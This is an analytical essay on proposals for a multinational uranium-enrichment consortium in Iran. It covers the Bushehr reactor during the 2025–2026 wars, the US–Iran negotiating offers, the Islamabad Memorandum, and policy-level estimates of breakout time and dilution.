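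On 19 June the Israeli military said that it had struck Bushehr, then called the statement a mistake. Another military official would neither confirm nor deny a strike, according to The National (2025). In *IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*, Grossi (2025) told the Security Council on 20 June that the claim of a strike was wrong. Russians were at the plant, and the war did not damage its reactor.

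### Bushehr in 2026

Explosions came much closer in the next war. Rosatom had sent its employees' children home before the war. On 28 February, the day it began, Rosatom announced that it had evacuated nearly 100 people from Iran but was keeping its personnel at the Bushehr plant, according to Reuters' *Russian Rosatom evacuates people from Iran, keeps staff at Bushehr plant* (2026).

The Jerusalem Post reported that about 639 Russians were still in Iran. Citing an unnamed source, it also reported that Moscow had protested to Israel after a strike near housing used by workers at the Bushehr plant. Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, described blown-out windows and dust over residential areas. But he said the warring parties were "refraining from direct attacks on the Bushehr plant, at least for now", according to World Nuclear News' *Construction of Bushehr nuclear power units 'remains a priority'*.

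On 17 March a projectile destroyed a structure 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, the IAEA confirmed (World Nuclear News, *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*). It was unclear what the projectile was, according to 1News (2026). About 480 Russians were still at the site. On 4 April a fragment from another projectile killed an Iranian guard. By then the area had been attacked four times during the war, according to an AFP report carried by Space War. The IAEA later confirmed from satellite images that one strike had landed 75 metres from the edge of the site, but it found no damage to the plant (Reuters, 2026).

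Buses carrying Russian staff left about 20 minutes after the strike on 4 April. Rosatom evacuated 198 people that day, as it had planned before the strike, according to Bobrova's *Russia evacuates 198 more staff from Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant, agencies report* (2026). The Israeli broadcaster Kan reported that senior Israeli officers had coordinated the evacuation with Russia (*Russia said coordinating with IDF on evacuation of workers*, 2026). By 13 April only 20 Russians remained, mostly top managers and people responsible for equipment safety (AFP, *Almost all Russian staff pulled from Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant*, 2026).

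Rosatom's staff returned to Bushehr slowly. World Nuclear News' *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* reported the first five returns in August, when Likhachev said that a full return would have to wait for a final agreement between Washington and Tehran. On 13 November he said that 180 staff were at the site and that he planned to increase the number to 300, according to Sputnik Arabic's *ليخاتشيوف* (2026) and Press TV's *Rosatom to increase personnel at Iran’s Bushehr nuclear plant to 300* (2026).

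None of this proves that anyone aimed at the reactor, or that anyone broke a promise to Russia, because by Putin's account the 2025 assurance covered the staff and not the ground around the plant. But Russia did not trust the protection enough to leave most of its people there, and went from more than 600 people in Iran to 20 at the plant in about six weeks.

A consortium's foreign engineers are supposed to notice if the host diverts uranium. If they go home when war threatens, the partners lose their best source of warning just when the host may most want a bomb.

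### Other reasons to leave Bushehr alone

IAEA inspectors visited Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan before the bombing of June 2025, but no foreign partner owned or ran these sites. An attacker had reasons other than the Russian staff at Bushehr to treat that plant differently, so its survival does not show that the staff protected it.

Grossi told the Security Council that a direct hit on the running reactor could release a great deal of radioactivity. He said a strike that cut the plant's only two power lines could do the same, because the core might then melt. People as far as several hundred kilometres away might have to shelter, leave or take iodine. Governments in the region had contacted Grossi about this within hours. The plant holds 72 tonnes of fuel and 210 tonnes of spent fuel, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

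Natanz carried much less of this risk. The first Israeli attacks wrecked its power supply and functionally destroyed the above-ground part of its pilot plant, but radiation outside the site stayed at normal levels. Grossi was mainly worried about toxic chemicals inside the site. After the American strikes on Fordow, he expected "very significant damage" to the centrifuges there, but radiation levels outside also remained normal (UN News (2025)).

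Bushehr also adds little to Iran's ability to make a bomb quickly. It has no centrifuges, so destroying it would not lengthen breakout time. Russia supplies its fuel and has agreed to take the spent fuel back, which should leave Iran with less material to misuse. But much of the spent fuel has apparently stayed at the plant, since 210 tonnes is roughly eight to ten years' worth. Iran would need a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium in spent fuel, and it is not known to have one.

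The table sets these cases side by side.

| Site and date | Foreign staff | Risk of serious fallout | Attacker's fear of a bomb from the site | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | 100–150 | Low before start-up | High | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| Bushehr, 1984–1988 | Some Germans | Low, no fuel | Unclear | Iraq bombed it repeatedly |
| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, June 2025 | Visiting inspectors only | Low | High | Israel and the United States bombed them |
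| Arak heavy-water reactor, June 2025 | None known | None, no nuclear material | High | Israel bombed it |
| Tehran research reactor, June 2025 | None known | High, in a large city | Low | No reported hit |
| Bushehr, June 2025 | Up to 600 Russians | Very high | Low | No hit |
| Bushehr, 2026 | Hundreds of Russians, then 20 | Very high | Low | Strikes nearby, reactor undamaged |

The risk of fallout fits the pattern of attacks better than the presence of foreign staff does. Israel bombed Osirak even though foreign technicians worked there, while attackers spared the Tehran research reactor, which had none. They hit unfinished reactors but not working ones. There are too few cases to rule out that the Russian staff at Bushehr also mattered, perhaps by making Israel more careful about what it hit nearby. But the danger of fallout and the small military gain from a strike would be enough to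 explain why the Bushehr reactor survived.

The Russian withdrawal might have distinguished between these explanations, because by mid-April a strike would have endangered few Russians but released just as much radiation. But the ceasefire had begun five days before the last large group left, so the attackers had much less reason to reconsider the target.

Bushehr's survival is poor evidence that Natanz would have survived with Russians or Saudis working there. A shared enrichment plant would have foreign engineers, as Bushehr does, but not the reactor's fallout risk. It would also be the kind of plant that Israel and the United States most wanted to destroy.

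The cases are even weaker evidence on whether foreign investment protects a site. Iraq had bought Osirak, and Iran was the customer at Bushehr, so the foreign companies stood to lose contracts more than property of their own. Governments that had paid for a third of an enrichment plant might object more strongly to a strike than France did in 1981, but they might also decide not to rebuild, as France eventually did with Osirak.

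### Hostages and human shields

Nephew and Clawson warn that Iran could use foreign staff as human shields. Their warning and the hope that foreign staff would protect a site both assume that governments are reluctant to bomb certain foreigners. Any such reluctance would help Iran whether it was enriching uranium only for fuel or for a weapon. Partners would want their people to stay while Iran kept its promises and leave as soon as it broke them, but Iran controls the roads and airports and could stop them from leaving.

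Iran let Russian engineers leave by bus in April 2026. It had little reason to stop them, since Russia was a friendly country and Iran wanted them back to finish two reactors. A government racing to build a bomb might instead hold foreign staff to deter an attack. Iran held 52 Americans from the embassy in Tehran for 444 days from November 1979. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq placed hundreds of foreigners at military and industrial sites to discourage bombing. It released them in December, a month before the American-led air campaign began, so it is unknown whether their presence would have prevented the bombing.

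Holding foreign staff hostage would help Iran most at a large plant, which could enrich enough uranium for a bomb during even a short stand-off. At a plant as small as the 2015 agreement allowed, Iran might have to hold them for most of a year while other governments negotiated, tightened sanctions or planned a rescue.

A consortium could keep fewer foreigners on site and rely more on cameras, but a smaller foreign staff would protect the site less and might notice less. Thomson and Forden's plan, with foreigners in the majority on every shift, would provide the most observers and potential hostages.

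### Which attackers held back

Foreign workers did little to deter countries already at war with the host. Iran bombed Osirak in 1980 while French technicians were working on the project, and Iraq attacked Bushehr again after killing a German there. In 1981 Israel was not fighting a declared campaign against Iraq and cared about its relations with France. It changed the timing of its raid on Osirak to spare French lives, but still bombed the reactor.

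By Putin's account, Israel and the United States came close to promising Russia in 2025 that they would spare a nuclear site. But both governments valued their relations with Russia, a nuclear power, and had little reason to hit the site. There is no known case in which Israel wanted to destroy a nuclear site and held back because of the foreigners inside. Israel would find it much harder to attack a plant with American staff, but no American engineers have ever worked in an Iranian enrichment plant, so this is untested. American staff would not protect the plant from their own government, which could order them out before bombing it.

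## The consortium offers of 2025 and 2026 and the wars that overtook them

In May 2025 Washington and Tehran began negotiating over a shared enrichment plant, with the United States as a possible partner. Their talks had started in April. The month before, President Trump had reportedly written to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, giving Iran sixty days to reach a deal or face military strikes, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The United States and Iran Must Overcome Four Challenges for Nuclear Talks* (2025). From 12 April Oman carried most of the messages between Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi.

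Neither side initially proposed joint ownership. Iran offered a three-stage plan. It would first lower its enrichment to 3.67%, then permanently give up high-level enrichment and readmit inspectors, and finally send its highly enriched uranium to another country. Iran would have received money or sanctions relief at each stage, and it wanted the US Congress to approve the deal so that no president could cancel it alone. The American position was less settled. Witkoff said on 14 April that Iran would have to cap enrichment at 3.67%, and a day later that it would have to stop enriching, according to a United States Institute of Peace timeline. In Rome on 19 April, the Americans turned down Iran's invitation to invest in its nuclear industry.

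### Iran's idea of May 2025

At the fourth round, in Muscat on 11 May, Araghchi proposed that Iran enrich uranium jointly with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, possibly with American investment. RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program* reconstructed the plan from Iranian media and officials. Iran would keep enriching, but only to the low levels that power reactors need, and its Arab partners would receive uranium from the plant. Their representatives, and perhaps Americans, would stay at the site permanently. Iran would thus share ownership of the plant but keep it on its own soil.

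Saudi Arabia and the UAE had little to gain from the fuel. *Trump Touts Progress on Iran Nuclear Deal* (Davenport, 2025) notes that the UAE has four power reactors and Saudi Arabia plans two. But Iran's whole enrichment industry was too small to keep even one large reactor running. The two countries would have gained insight into Iran's programme and some influence over it. Davenport thought it unclear whether either government would support the plan.

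Sources disagree about how the United States replied. Davenport reports that Washington denied that the talks in Oman had touched on a joint venture, but the Carnegie Endowment writes that the American side rejected the idea in that round. The date is also uncertain. Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* cites a New York Times report that Araghchi had raised the consortium with Witkoff in the third round, on 26 April, though he may have raised it more than once. The denial is hard to accept, because within three weeks a consortium was at the centre of Witkoff's written offer.

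### The American proposal of 31 May

The American version of the consortium proposal reached Iran through Oman. According to Iroon, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, an Iranian member of parliament, told reporters after a 25 May briefing by Araghchi that the Omanis had proposed a six-month suspension of enrichment and a regional consortium that would add to the oversight of Iran's work. He said Iran had not accepted either idea. Witkoff had described his terms only orally, and the Iranians asked for them in writing. Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, took the text to Tehran on 31 May, according to Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer*.

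Fassihi, Sanger and Swan (2025) spoke to Iranian and European officials and give the fullest description of the US proposal in *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*. The United States would help Iran get new power reactors and would negotiate the construction of enrichment plants under a consortium of countries in the region. Iran could enrich at a low level in the meantime, but would have to stop its own enrichment as soon as it saw some benefit from either promise.

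Axios reported that during the interim period Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3%, leave its underground plants idle and run its above-ground plants only to make reactor fuel. Possible members of the consortium were the United States, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Turkey. It would supply any member or neighbour that wanted nuclear power, and the IAEA would monitor the consortium.

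When Iran would have to stop enriching depended on which benefits counted. Because an enrichment plant takes years to build, Iran could have kept its own centrifuges running for years if it had to stop only when the shared plant delivered fuel, and it would have had a reason to delay construction. If a reactor contract or the easing of one sanction was enough, Iran might have had to shut down long before the new plant produced anything. It would then have depended on partners who no longer urgently needed to finish the plant. After Iran's experience with Eurodif, its negotiators were unlikely to leave the choice of benefits vague.

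Trump added to the confusion on 2 June by posting that the United States would not allow any enrichment, although Fassihi and colleagues suggest that he may have meant the final stage. The text was also unclear about which sanctions would be lifted and how much of its existing programme Iran would have to dismantle. An Iranian official also worried that the best of the hundreds of scientists at Natanz and Fordow might leave the country if they lost their jobs while the consortium took shape. A government would have that worry whether it wanted to keep the option of a bomb or to have a nuclear industry.

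### Outside Iran, inside Iran or on an island

The American text did not specify a location for the shared plant, but US officials said it could not be in Iran. A senior Iranian official told Axios that a consortium inside Iran "may warrant consideration" and that one outside was "certainly doomed to fail". Esmail Baghaei, the foreign ministry's spokesman, said Iran would welcome a consortium but that it could not replace enrichment in Iran, according to *Island vibes?* (Sinaiee, 2025). Iran and Russia had disagreed over almost the same point in 2006.

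Axios suggested that the two sides might compromise by having a group of countries oversee the enrichment. The United States could then say that Iran was no longer enriching uranium by itself, and Iran could say that enrichment had continued on its soil. Omani and Saudi officials sought a similar ambiguity about location by discussing a site on an island in the Persian Gulf. Two Iranian officials told Fassihi and colleagues that Iran's negotiators would bargain for one of the country's own islands, perhaps Kish or Qeshm. Israel Hayom cited an Arab source who suggested Abu Musa or one of the two Tunbs, islands that Iran controls and the UAE claims. Iranians on social media objected that using these islands would weaken Iran's claim to them.

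Sinaiee also describes a plan that Mousavian and others had promoted to spread the work across several countries. Oman would host the plant and Iran would operate it. Saudi Arabia would process the ore and store the enriched uranium, and the commercial office would be in the UAE.

These sites would have differed greatly in a crisis. Iran could have seized a plant on Kish about as easily as one at Natanz, and the same is true of Abu Musa, where its forces have been since 1971. A plant on an Omani or Saudi island would have been harder to seize, because Iran would have had to land troops in a foreign country. Any island plant would at least have been easy to watch. Fassihi and colleagues point out that Iran's main plants were underground, one of them deep inside a mountain to protect it from Israeli attack. By moving to an open island, Iran would have given up that protection and relied on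 its partners to prevent a raid.

Of these variants, the Omani-hosted one would probably have changed an attacker's reasoning most. The centrifuges would have been out of Iran's reach, and so would the enriched uranium, with Saudi Arabia storing it. But Iranian engineers would have kept their skills, and the plan would have meant little unless Iran closed its enrichment plants at home.

Iranian conservatives objected to this. Javan, a daily linked to the Revolutionary Guards, wrote that "zero enrichment is the code name for the consortium," Iran International reported. On 4 June Khamenei rejected the American proposal in a speech and said that a halt to enrichment inside Iran was out of the question. On 9 June Baghaei called the offer unacceptable and promised a counter-proposal through Oman. According to TRT World's *Iran rejects US nuclear deal, to offer alternative via Oman* (2025), an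 Iranian diplomat named three unresolved points: enriching uranium on Iranian soil, shipping all the highly enriched uranium abroad, and lifting sanctions.

The Carnegie Endowment puts much of the blame on Trump. It argues that the June proposal made a critical concession by allowing some enrichment for a time, and that his public insistence on zero enrichment then led Iran to refuse. His posts cannot have helped, and new American sanctions a few days after a promised pause did further damage. But the proposal would still have eventually ended enrichment in Iran, and Khamenei rejected it for that reason. If Trump had said less in public, the negotiations might have lasted longer, but Iran would probably still have rejected those terms.

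### June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, thirteen days after the written American offer and two days before the sixth round of talks was due to open in Muscat. The United States had shared intelligence with Israel beforehand, and Trump justified the attack by saying his sixty-day deadline had run out. On 22 June, American aircraft and cruise missiles struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Washington brokered a ceasefire on 24 June. The war killed 1,190 people in Iran and at least 28 in Israel, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

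Before the bombing in June 2025, partners in a consortium would have bought into a working enrichment industry. Afterwards Iran said that its enrichment had stopped, and in February 2026 Albusaidi and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, both said that Iran was not enriching. From then on Iran was bargaining for permission to start again, with a stock of uranium that inspectors could not see as leverage.

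Many people in Iran also believed that the Americans had used the talks to hide preparations for the attack. Whether or not they were right, Iranian negotiators went into the next round knowing that the attack had come even though further talks were scheduled.

### Iran's ideas before Geneva

Talks resumed in February 2026 while American warships gathered in the region. This time Iranian officials suggested several different kinds of consortium in quick succession.

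On 2 February one of them told Reuters that Iran was ready to hand over 400 kg of highly enriched uranium and accept "zero enrichment under a consortium arrangement", as Iran International reported in *Iran, US officials may meet in Turkey in coming days* (2026). If the official meant that Iran would stop enriching and let the consortium do it elsewhere, this went further than anything Iran had said in 2025. He may also have meant only that Iran would not enrich alone. Within hours Ali Bagheri, of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, denied any plan to send uranium abroad, according to Iran International's *Iran official says no plan to transfer enriched uranium abroad* (2026).

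By the second round, on 17 February, the idea had become much smaller. Iranian officials spoke of a regional consortium to make fuel plates, the flat fuel elements used in research reactors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Torre News' *Iran considering sending enriched uranium to Russia* (2026). Because a fuel-plate factory has no centrifuges, sharing one would let the partners see where the enriched uranium went but give them no control over enrichment. The same officials suggested that Iran might pause enrichment for up to three years and send some of its stock to a country such as Russia. Three days later, Devdiscourse's *U.S.-Iran Nuclear Talks* (2026) reported instead that Iran had not offered a pause and that the United States had not asked for zero enrichment.

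On 22 February a senior Iranian official told Reuters that Iran would seriously consider another combination of measures: sending half of its most highly enriched uranium abroad, diluting the other half and helping to set up a regional enrichment consortium (Hafezi, 2026, *Exclusive-Tehran is ready for nuclear concessions if US meets demands*). In return it wanted an end to economic sanctions and American recognition of its right to enrich. American firms could also work as contractors in its oil and gas fields. A stake in Iranian oil might give Washington something to lose in a war, as Iran had hoped shares in Natanz would for its neighbours, but it would not help anyone monitor the centrifuges.

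### What Iran offered in Geneva

Witkoff and Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner met Araghchi in Geneva on 26 February, with Albusaidi mediating. Iran has not published the proposal it brought. Accounts of it come from people with reasons to describe it favourably or unfavourably, and from reporters who heard about it beforehand.

The day before, an Arab diplomat told the Israeli broadcaster Kan that Iran would suspend enrichment for seven years but the Americans wanted at least ten (Iran International, *Iran offered to cut enrichment but keep stockpile*, 2026). On the day itself, The Wall Street Journal listed three Iranian ideas: enriching to only 1.5%, stopping for some years, or enriching through an Arab-Iranian consortium based in Iran (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence*, 2026, which survives in summary). Albusaidi gave his own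 version on American television on 27 February (CBS News, *Full Transcript*). After the war began, two senior American officials described the document to reporters (Times of Israel, *US officials say diplomatic path was at dead end*, 2026). The most careful reconstruction is *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (2026), by Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours negotiated limits. Davenport had not seen the proposal, but she had heard officials describe it and worked from recordings and transcripts of Witkoff's briefings.

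| Account | Pause in enrichment | Enrichment afterwards | Existing stockpile | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hafezi, from an Iranian official | Not mentioned | A recognised right to enrich | Half abroad, half diluted | Yes, regional |
| Iran International, from an Arab diplomat | Seven years | About 3.6% | Stays in Iran | Not mentioned |
| Faucon and colleagues | Some years, as one option | 1.5%, as another option | Stays in Iran | Yes, based in Iran, as a third option |
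| CBS News, from Albusaidi | Not mentioned | Left open, with no stockpile | Diluted and made into fuel | Not mentioned |
| Times of Israel, from US officials | Not mentioned | More than five times the 2015 level | Handed to the United States | Not mentioned |
| Davenport | Several years | Up to 20%, for research reactors | Diluted | Not mentioned |

The best-supported figure for the enrichment level in Iran's offer is 20%. Davenport and the American officials disagree about almost everything else, but both describe a written plan for ten years of enrichment, scaled to reactors that Iran had or meant to build, and "more than five times the 2015 level" amounts to 20%. The lower figures appear in reports from before or during the meeting and may have been alternatives that Iran mentioned but did not write down, so the offer was probably less contradictory than it looks in the table.

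Albusaidi and Araghchi both said that Iran would dilute its stockpile. Only the American officials spoke of Iran handing material to the United States, which Iran was publicly refusing to do at the time. An Iranian official told Al Jazeera that his government "completely rejected" any transfer, as well as permanent zero enrichment, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Iran Rejects 'Zero Uranium Enrichment' in Latest Round of Nuclear Talks*.

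The consortium is the most doubtful element, because it appears in two press reports of Iran's ideas but in none of the descriptions of the document. Araghchi may have raised it in person or left it out. Either way, it was no longer the basis of the whole deal, as it had been nine months earlier.

### Whether the offer would have kept Iran from a quick bomb

Albusaidi thought the most important part was Iran's promise not to accumulate enriched uranium. He called it a breakthrough that made the argument over enrichment "less relevant", because a country without a stockpile could not make a bomb whether it enriched or not. He also promised full verification by the IAEA and was confident that even American inspectors would eventually be allowed in.

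The stockpile promise was valuable, but his conclusion goes too far, since a host could still make a bomb's worth of enriched uranium by feeding natural uranium into its centrifuges. Davenport reports that Iran asked for up to 30 cascades of its IR-6 centrifuges. With about 175 machines per cascade and about 5 SWU a year per machine, a common estimate, 30 cascades would provide roughly 26,000 SWU a year. If rearranging the plant took 30 days, as in the earlier examples, Iran would have needed about 95 days to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium, or about 37 days if it had a bomb's worth of 20% uranium ready to feed in.

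These figures help explain Witkoff's claim in his briefing that Iran wanted 20% uranium in order to "peel off two months" from the work of enriching for a bomb. Davenport could not see where he got the number, but the gap between 95 and 37 days is about two months. Iran would save that time only if it kept the 20% uranium as gas, which it had offered not to do. At full capacity, the plant could produce enough 20% feed for one bomb in about ten weeks, so inspectors would have had to check every few weeks that Iran was turning the gas into fuel. Accounts of the Geneva meeting suggest that nobody discussed verification in that detail.

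The size of the plant was harder for Iran to justify, and the American officials' suspicion of it was reasonable. The Tehran research reactor, which makes medical isotopes, uses 5–7 kg of 20% uranium a year. Producing that takes about 270 SWU by the usual formula, or a third of one cascade's capacity. The other 29 cascades were for reactors that did not exist, and Davenport notes that Iran has often announced reactors and not built them. The officials said they had consulted Grossi and concluded that Iran was asking for more than seven times as much uranium as its medical work needed.

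Their case about the existing reactor was weaker. Witkoff called the reactor a cover for stockpiling because Iran had seven or eight years' worth of fuel there. The IAEA had published the amount, 45.5 kg, which was too little for a bomb. The uranium was also in finished fuel assemblies, which Iran would have had to turn back into gas, and Israel had destroyed the conversion plant in June. Davenport concludes that Witkoff misread the proposal and so dismissed it too early. Yet she concedes that the offer, which she treats as an opening bid, was not strict enough as it stood to be an effective barrier to a weapon.

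### Fuel for free

The American terms had also changed since 2025. Washington now wanted Iran to dismantle Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan and hand its enriched uranium to the United States. Witkoff had told a private gathering that any deal would have to last indefinitely, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He offered Iran fuel at no charge instead of a consortium. Officials quoted in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) called this "free nuclear fuel forever".

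The Americans meant their offer of fuel partly as a test. They reasoned that if Iran wanted only isotopes and electricity, it would welcome the fuel. The Iranians called the offer an assault on their dignity and insisted on their right to enrich, and American officials took this as proof that Iran wanted to keep a path to the bomb.

The officials could not learn much from the test, because Iran was likely to refuse whether it wanted a weapon or doubted the supplier. It had plenty of reason to doubt the United States, which had left the 2015 agreement and had bombed Iran during the previous talks. Shipping the fuel from America would also require a nuclear cooperation agreement between the two countries, which Congress could block, and Davenport found no sign that Witkoff had raised this. The consortium proposed in May 2025 would at least have given Iran several partners and a share in the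 plant. Under the February 2026 offer, Iran would have relied for its free fuel on a single supplier that could stop deliveries and with which it was nearly at war.

Kushner reported to Trump that an "Obama-plus" deal was possible but would take months. Albusaidi believed the two sides could agree on the outline at once and carry it out within ninety days. Experts were to meet in Vienna on 2 March. Trump said on 27 February that he was not happy with the talks, and he authorised the attack that afternoon. Davenport thinks Trump had probably decided on war before the Geneva round ended.

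### From the strikes of 28 February to the Islamabad Memorandum

The American and Israeli strikes of 28 February 2026 killed Khamenei and several of his military advisers. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Gulf states, where it also hit energy plants. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied gas normally passes, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April.

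Bargaining over uranium continued during the truce. In May Iran offered to send some of its highly enriched stock to a third country but refused to dismantle its plants, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Makes New Offer on Uranium in Response to US, WSJ Says* (2026). But on 5 June Reuters' *Factbox-What issues do the US and Iran need to resolve* (2026) reported that reopening the strait had become Washington's top priority.

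The Islamabad Memorandum followed on 17 June (18 June by some accounts). Trump signed it in Versailles and President Masoud Pezeshkian in Tehran. An American official read the full text to reporters, and the transcript is in Axios' *READ* (2026). Two of the memorandum's fourteen paragraphs deal with the nuclear programme.

In the memorandum, Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons. Iran and the United States agreed to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. They put off enrichment, which they would "discuss" as part of a final deal within 60 days. Until then, Iran would keep its programme as it was, and the United States would add no sanctions and send no more forces. The memorandum also included a plan for at least $300 billion of reconstruction and a promise that a binding Security Council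 resolution would endorse the final deal. It did not mention a consortium, foreign shareholders or partners' staff at Iranian plants.

Joint ownership had given way to limits on enrichment, custody of the stockpile and guarantees against another attack, most likely for practical reasons. There was no working plant to share. The stockpile was the quickest route to a bomb, and changing who owned the centrifuges would not have addressed it. Partners had also become harder to find, because Iran had spent the spring firing at the states that were supposed to join, and a Gulf government that had just lost a power plant or a gas terminal to Iranian drones was unlikely to send its engineers to Natanz.

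The promised guarantee resembled one that had already failed. The Security Council also endorsed the 2015 agreement, and the United States left it less than three years later. In 2025 Iran had asked for a vote in Congress, which would have been harder for a president to ignore, but the memorandum did not provide for one.

### Dilution on site

In RT's *Trump's Iran gamble now enters its hardest phase*, Anton Khlopkov, who directs a research centre on energy and security in Moscow, interpreted the memorandum as committing Iran not to build new enrichment plants for now, but found no clear answer on whether it could enrich later. He also pointed out that diluting highly enriched uranium with a lower grade requires no enrichment technology, although making a suitable diluent might if the product is to be useful as power-reactor fuel.

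The quantities explain why the two sides kept quarrelling over a point that seemed settled. To bring 440.9 kg of uranium at 60% down to 3.67%, Iran would have to mix it with about 8.4 tonnes of natural uranium, producing 8.8 tonnes of reactor-grade material that still contained all the original uranium-235. On the figures used earlier for a seized plant, Iran could enrich that material again into enough for about eleven bombs. Each bomb would take some 1,800 SWU, over ten times as much as starting from 60%. Dilution would therefore cause a long delay as long as Iran had few centrifuges, but a shorter one if it rebuilt its enrichment industry.

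In February, Albusaidi had spoken of diluting Iran's enriched uranium to the natural level. Adding natural uranium could never bring it that low, so Iran would need roughly 64 tonnes of depleted uranium, the waste from enrichment, if it contained 0.3% uranium-235. The diluted uranium would be useless for a bomb unless Iran enriched it again from the start, but Iran also could not use it in the Tehran reactor or at Bushehr.

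Besides its 60% uranium, Iran had another 184 kg enriched to up to 20% and about six tonnes enriched to up to 5% in June 2025, by the IAEA's count. Given enough centrifuges and time, those six tonnes alone could supply up to a dozen bombs. An agreement that covered only the most highly enriched material would leave them in place.

Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that in the weeks after the signing the Americans still seemed to want the diluted uranium removed from Iran, which wanted to keep it. The gap on enrichment had narrowed. Trump told The New York Times on 14 June that he could accept a 15-year suspension, and Iran was open to a shorter one. A suspension of any length was a retreat from a permanent end to enrichment. But the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that the memorandum did not bind Israel and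 that Iran must give up its entire nuclear programme.

The parties never got far into these questions. Negotiators met in Switzerland on 21–22 June and in Doha on 30 June, and set up working groups on nuclear issues, sanctions and monitoring. Vice President JD Vance reported good progress on the nuclear side, but Baghaei said the parties had not discussed details. They could not even agree on inspections. Grossi said inspections would take place, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there was no plan for access to the bombed sites. American forces struck Iran again in late June, after blaming it for drone attacks on two ships in the strait. The truce had collapsed by the second week of July, after further attacks on shipping.

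### The position in December 2026

Since the August deadline passed, most known proposals have been about where the uranium should go. In late September Iran suggested diluting its highly enriched uranium and then transferring it to a third party, according to Harisi's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026). That would have met both American demands. Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026) reported that several days of talks between Iran and Qatari mediators ended at the beginning of November with altered proposals but no breakthrough. Later in November, Iran's security chief again ruled out sending the uranium abroad.

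Baghaei said on 15 November that Iran had held no nuclear talks lately and would not suspend or reduce enrichment, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). Iran had said earlier in the year that it was not enriching, so unless it had quietly restarted, he was defending the right to enrich rather than ongoing enrichment. Six days later, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) described the talks as stalled over the stockpile.

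Russia's proposed role, like the consortium, has shrunk. In 2005 Russia offered Iran co-ownership of an enrichment business on Russian soil. In February 2026 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, offered only to take Iran's uranium. Russia would hold the material, and Iran would have no plant to co-own. An attacker might prefer this to many of the consortium plans, because it would remove the stock without leaving a shared plant in Iran for anyone to seize. Iran would again depend on one foreign government, with no seat on a board.

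Scholars such as von Hippel and Mousavian still support shared enrichment, and in April they believed that Iran would still accept multinational control of enrichment on its soil. But neither Tehran nor Washington has included a consortium in its known terms since the June memorandum. On 5 December Araghchi called for a new security structure among the region's states and described the memorandum as an "available basis" for talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

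The remaining dispute is largely about the order of the steps. According to *An Iran-US deal is still possible* (Higashi, 2026), the Americans want a comprehensive deal in "one big shot", with the strait open, inspectors back and the highly enriched uranium diluted and disposed of. Iran wants to go step by step, as it did in April 2025, when it reasoned that it should keep the stockpile until the Americans had carried out their side because it would have little left to bargain with without it. The Americans do not want to wait because of that same stockpile. A consortium would not have settled this dispute, since one side would still have had to make the first concession.

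Araghchi said in an interview published on 6 December that Washington could start by either meeting Iran's seven demands or taking smaller steps to build confidence so that technical talks on those demands could begin. He added that Iran was ready for another war and better prepared than for the last one, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

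## Whether shared ownership would have met the attackers' reasons

Israel and the United States gave public reasons for attacking Iran in June 2025 and February 2026, and we can check each reason against what a jointly owned enrichment plant would have changed. We cannot know what either government would have done if a consortium had been running Iran's enrichment.

### What the attackers said they were preventing

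When Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, its prime minister gave mostly nuclear reasons. Netanyahu (2025), in *Operation Rising Lion*, said that Iran had enriched enough uranium for nine bombs, had taken new steps to turn it into weapons and could have a weapon within a year, perhaps within months. He also complained that Iran refused to give up enrichment. He said the hardest decision for a leader was to "thwart a danger before it is fully materialized", which fairly describes a preventive attack.

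In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*, Israel's UN ambassador and foreign minister (Danon and Sa'ar, 2025) gave the Security Council a longer list of reasons. They wrote that Iran planned to build 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years and had surrounded Israel with armed groups. But they said that a "critical development" in Iran's secret weapons work, which they did not describe, had prompted the attack. In *Statement by Ambassador Daniel Meron*, Meron (2025) told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva only that the work was going on in "various secret underground facilities". If that was true, a shared plant could have done little to stop it, because Iran would hardly have shown such places to its partners at Natanz. The IAEA, however, had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

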